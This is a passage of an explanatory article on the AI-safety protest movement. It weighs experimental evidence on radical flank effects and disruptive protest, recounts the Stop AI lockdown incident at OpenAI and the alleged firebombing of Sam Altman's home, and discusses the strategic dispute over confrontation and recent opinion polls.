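Support for more moderate campaigners can rise because of the contrast. Someone who has just read about the chain may find a PauseAI volunteer with a placard sensible, and a politician who wants to look concerned about AI can invite the volunteer in. Support can also fall because of guilt by association. If the public sees everyone who worries about superintelligence as one group, the most extreme member's behaviour counts against all of them.

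Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that radicals helped moderates, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). But it is hard to tell from donation records whether the radicals' actions or the moderates' gains came first. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that radicals sometimes turn to harsher tactics because moderates are already getting all the attention. Researchers can avoid this problem by running experiments in which they decide who reads about which protest.

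### Experiments on disruptive protest

Disruptive protests usually make people think worse of the protesters. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology news site Psyciencia. Participants read about movements such as animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion, and they supported a movement less when it blocked highways or vandalised property than when it protested mildly. In five of the experiments, people who disliked the tactics also became less supportive of the cause itself, largely regardless of their earlier views. They felt less connection with the protesters because they thought the protesters had behaved immorally.

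Nylund and colleagues showed descriptions of climate protests to 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. A blockade with spray paint hurt the activists' image more than a rally with placards, but the researchers found no sign that it reduced support for the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). In a survey experiment by Joly, people disliked climate activists obstructing the public, but the obstruction didn't significantly change their support for the activists' goals.

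*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports less favorable results for protesters from the largest of these experiments, which used a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Some of them read about one of four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about extreme protests became less supportive of the activists and of climate policies such as a carbon tax, and less willing to join the movement. These drops were larger for more extreme protests.

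Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that experiments like these give every protest an audience of the same size. A blockade usually gets far more coverage than a picket, so it could win over more people even if it persuades a smaller share of its audience. For example, a picket that 10,000 people hear about would win over 500 if it persuaded 5% of them, while a blockade that a million people hear about would win over 10,000 if it persuaded only 1%.

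That calculation holds only if the blockade persuades more people than it puts off. If the readers who turn against the cause outnumber those who join it by 1% of the million, the movement loses 10,000 supporters overall. The French results suggest that this can happen. Still, a protest can get people talking about a subject they had never considered, and that effect is hard to reproduce in a survey where the researcher has already raised the subject.

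The campaign group Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. Its tactics were unpopular, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab, which researches protest, credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. More moderate groups then made progress on the issue, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

### When radicals help moderates

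Simpson and colleagues tested the flank effect directly with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate. Participants first read about an activist group that had either a moderate or a radical aim and used either peaceful or radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the group with radical tactics blocked the offices of meat producers and poured animal blood on delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group.

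People supported the moderate group more if the other group had used radical tactics. Average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a longer scale. Both gains were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers varied). In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain.

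In the animal rights study, the first group's tactics mattered much more than its aims. If the same holds for AI, Stop AI does more to make PauseAI look moderate by locking doors than by asking for a permanent ban. But Stop AI combines radical tactics with a radical aim, and when the first group in the study had a radical aim, its tactics made almost no difference to the moderates. They scored 5.17 after radical tactics and 5.12 after peaceful ones. Nearly all the benefit to the moderates from radical tactics came when the first group had a moderate aim. The difference between the two cases narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

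Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design may favour a positive result, because people read about the two groups one after the other, which encourages comparison. In ordinary life, someone might read about a blockade months before meeting a PauseAI volunteer and remember only that AI protesters cause trouble. The French experiment found no evidence of the same benefit to a moderate climate group.

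In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week trying to block the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and much milder group. If there were no such link, a result this strong would turn up about four times in a thousand. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to Social Change Lab's own account of the survey.

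This was a better test than having people read two paragraphs on a screen, but the researchers couldn't control who noticed the blockade. People who follow climate news would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might have been warming to Friends of the Earth anyway, especially as a UN climate summit took place that month. Two of the researchers, James Ozden and Cathy Rogers, have also argued publicly that disruption can help a cause, so it would be useful for sceptics to repeat the survey.

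There is little direct evidence about the effects of AI protests. Social Change Lab argues in a report on AI advocacy that social movements may suit a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably. That argument supports trying protest but doesn't measure what people thought after seeing one.

The climate results may not apply to AI protests. Most British people had heard of Friends of the Earth long before the M25 protests, so they could tell it apart from Just Stop Oil. PauseAI and Stop AI are both new, have confusingly similar names and worry about the same thing. People who don't know that they are separate groups can't compare PauseAI favourably with Stop AI.

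### The lockdown at OpenAI

By November 2025, Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, had fallen out with other members over the group's message, which a new leader, Matthew Hall, was making less apocalyptic. That month, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. Hall said that when he refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head and told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me", Morgan reported. Kirchner apologised, but Stop AI expelled him.

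On the morning of Friday 21 November, members found Kirchner's home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. They had already told the police they were worried about him, and they now warned security staff at the big AI companies. Just before 11am, someone called 911 about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people", according to Goldman.

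OpenAI kept its San Francisco employees indoors that afternoon. WIRED reported that an internal message described Kirchner as having "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The company told staff to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo. A senior member of its security team also said there was no sign of an active threat.

Much of this is still allegation. The account of the assault comes from Hall and Stop AI. On a police radio recording, officers were told that Kirchner might have bought weapons, but Stop AI said it hadn't believed he had any and knew of no specific threat. Kirchner hasn't given his side, and he was still missing when Wynd Kaufmyn's trial opened the next year.

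Kirchner's friends feared that he might hurt somebody else or himself. Hall spent two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys for him, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. Friends told Morgan that Kirchner had been consumed by the idea that AI might harm his sister.

Press coverage was more sensational. Futurism ran the headline *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*. City Journal wrote that Kirchner and Stop AI together had "the near-exact conditions necessary to create a righteous assassin", though it credited the group with raising the alarm.

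PauseAI US tried to distinguish itself from Stop AI. In a statement, it said that its organisers check the signs at its protests and reject any that might suggest violence, such as a picture of blood, and that one volunteer's job is to keep the pavement clear. It also disclosed that in February 2024 it had held a lawful protest outside OpenAI with Kirchner's previous group, No AGI. This was sensible, because a reporter would probably have found the connection.

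### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It started a small fire at the top of the driveway gate and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, after he went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly threw a chair at the door and threatened to burn the building down.

Prosecutors say he came to San Francisco to kill Altman. The SF District Attorney (2026) alleges that he brought a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets. Prosecutors also say he wrote a document, "Your Last Warning", that called for killing Altman and other AI executives and investors and included their addresses (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026).

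Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Federal prosecutors also charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, and said they were treating the attack as domestic terrorism. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson in the state case, Newsday (2026) reported.

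His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said her client had been in an acute mental health crisis. The two sides disagree mainly about his intent, which matters because attempted murder requires an intent to kill.

The court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of going to trial. Ward said the defence wasn't pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

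Reporters soon found that Moreno-Gama had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said he had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence. One, from December 2025, read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He was firmly told yes and stopped posting several months before the attack.

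Both groups said he had never been a member. Their accounts are plausible, since 34 messages in two years is fewer than two a month and anyone could join the server, but they come from the groups themselves. The denial also addresses only part of the criticism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, accepts that PauseAI US's leader, Holly Elmore, has never advocated violence, but argues that people who keep announcing humanity's imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers" without calling for violence.

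Some campaigners share part of this worry. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly asked people to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. The worry is reasonable, because someone who believes he has two years to save his family may decide that nonviolence is too slow.

This doesn't mean campaigners should keep quiet about a danger they believe is real. Heads of AI companies have given similar warnings, and a great many people have heard them without attacking anyone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment and violence at the margins. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Two cases, both involving troubled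 young men, are far too few to show whether protest groups cause or prevent violence.

### What followed for the groups

Stop AI suffered most. Its members blamed the loss of their subpoena against Altman on Kirchner's absence from the hearing where the court was due to discuss it. The group's last public event of 2025 was a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, where members with lanterns prayed for everyone's safety, including that of AI company staff. The group also cancelled a protest at OpenAI that Morgan had planned to attend. Extinction Rebellion activists began mentoring Stop AI's leaders on how to look after one another.

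By the time of Kaufmyn's trial in 2026, the group's events were poorly attended and it had a "meager online presence", according to Gazetteer SF. It had never been big, so it's hard to say how many people the Kirchner affair drove away. After the firebombing, Sizemore said some members were anxious about being linked to it.

PauseAI lost time and probably some goodwill. Elmore was flying to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and she faced questions about the suspect when she landed. She said she had no reason to think he was much involved with her group. There is no sign that either episode stopped the wider movement from growing. Marches in San Francisco drew nearly 200 people three weeks before the firebombing and hundreds three months after it. London's biggest march was in November 2026. The marches might have grown faster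 without the violence, but nobody can measure that.

The known police work after the firebombing concerned the suspect rather than the protest groups. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June officers were trying to identify a young woman who they thought might have helped the suspect. She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout.

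Newspapers were more willing to connect protest with violence. In July the Wall Street Journal opened an article about "hard-line activists" with Kirchner, then moved on to the firebombing and a gunman who had fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note reading "no data centers". Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) quotes the passage. The same article described people who had left their careers for think tanks, non-profits and street protest groups. Such coverage can create guilt by association, since a reader could easily conclude that the think tanks and the gunman belonged to the same movement.

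### The dispute over confrontation

People who agree that AI might kill everyone disagree bitterly about whether to protest. For years most of them worked quietly, as safety researchers inside the companies or as advisers to governments. They had reason to think this approach was working. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI included transparency rules, the UK AI Security Institute hired experts from leading laboratories to test models, and the European Union wrote testing requirements into its AI Act. In-house safety researchers also won large amounts of computing power.

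Nearly all the influence of AI safety organisations depends on people in power taking a few experts seriously. A company that lets outsiders test an unreleased model is often doing so voluntarily and could stop. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, warned in September 2025 that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". He also expected it to muddle the policy debate with unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, feared that an alliance with other opponents of AI would fill the movement with people who misunderstand the problem, and cited the arguments over data centres' water use as an example.

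Leicht probably saw the lockdown two months later as confirmation. But the companies don't seem to have punished researchers for what protesters did. In September 2026, after a summer of marches and five months after the firebombing, Anthropic promised outside evaluators more access than before. That is only one company, and others may have quietly become more wary, but it counts against the fear that pickets will lead companies to shut researchers out.

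Those who favour confrontation reply that the quiet approach has already failed. Trump cancelled Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. The industry had also become a political force. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of a network of campaign funds with more than $100 million to spend on politicians friendly to AI. They argue that a crowd of voters might match that influence in a way that polite experts can't.

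Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, thinks some people in AI safety are wrong to sort the companies into good guys and bad guys. He told Transformer that climate campaigners learned decades ago not to trust Exxon. If he is right, a researcher's access to a company may help the company more than the public, because the company can point to its safety team while it continues to race its competitors.

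*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that under current political limits, even a brilliant policy would be "as effective as a spiderweb trying to stop a Boeing 747". It says campaigners should first make a pause politically thinkable, even if governments eventually choose something else. Later events give this argument some support, because a senator has proposed a ban on superintelligence and chief executives discuss slowing down. Protest was probably not the main reason for these changes.

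Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the example of the British campaign against slavery, which combined sympathetic members of parliament with a mass movement. The campaign founded its committee in 1787, won a ban on the slave trade two decades later, and took about three more decades to end slavery itself. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long, but the quiet approach is slow too.

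The two camps are not always as opposed as they seem. A minister alarmed by a march still needs someone to draft a law, and will listen more closely to the adviser who drafts it. The serious conflict is over lawbreaking. A researcher can fairly easily explain that she has no connection to a picket, but after a firebombing she may have to answer for people she has never met, as Elmore did. The case for lawful protest is therefore much stronger than the case for blockades. The experiments found that blockades clearly harmed the activists and brought only small, uncertain gains for anyone else.

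### Polls

The public has become warier of AI while the protests have grown. In Britain, 72% of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in its 2023 survey. In the United States, 70% of adults expected AI to lead to job losses and 55% thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to a Quinnipiac University poll that the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026.

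The evidence is far too weak to credit protesters with the British rise. The 72% figure was already public in November 2025, before any of the large marches. PauseAI's biggest London protest up to that June had drawn a few dozen people, so most of those surveyed had probably never heard of it. Millions of people had used ChatGPT in the meantime, which is another possible cause.

Americans have many reasons besides the protests to turn against AI. The Wall Street Journal mentioned mass layoffs, data centres and hacking tools. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes a musician in Boise who found that AI had made songs with copyrighted music, and a farming couple in Indiana who feared that a planned data centre 300 yards from their home would drain the local water supply. The musician and the couple had never been politically active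 before, and they started campaigns because of these concerns rather than because of marches in San Francisco.

Opinion may also be driving the protests. Sign-ups to PauseAI's British campaign surged in September 2026 after news about rogue AI agents, and crowds grew afterwards. Public worry and protest attendance have both risen, but that doesn't prove that protesters caused the worry.

These polls also don't cover what most of the protesters want. People who fear for their jobs may want retraining or a tax on AI companies, and people who want regulation may be content with labels on AI-generated pictures. De Simone says a pause is "broadly popular" with Americans. If so, campaigners need to get people to act more than they need to persuade them, and they should worry about losing the support they have. He fears that AI could divide voters by party as climate change has, and PauseAI US tries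 to appeal to both sides. That may get harder now that opponents of AI range from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who agree on little else.

Researchers could test whether a march changes minds by copying the M25 study and surveying the same people shortly before and after the march. They would need to ask about a pause in AI development and about the campaign groups by name, and compare people who heard about the march with similar people who didn't. Even then, bad news about AI that week could cause the same change in opinion, so they would have to repeat the survey for several marches.
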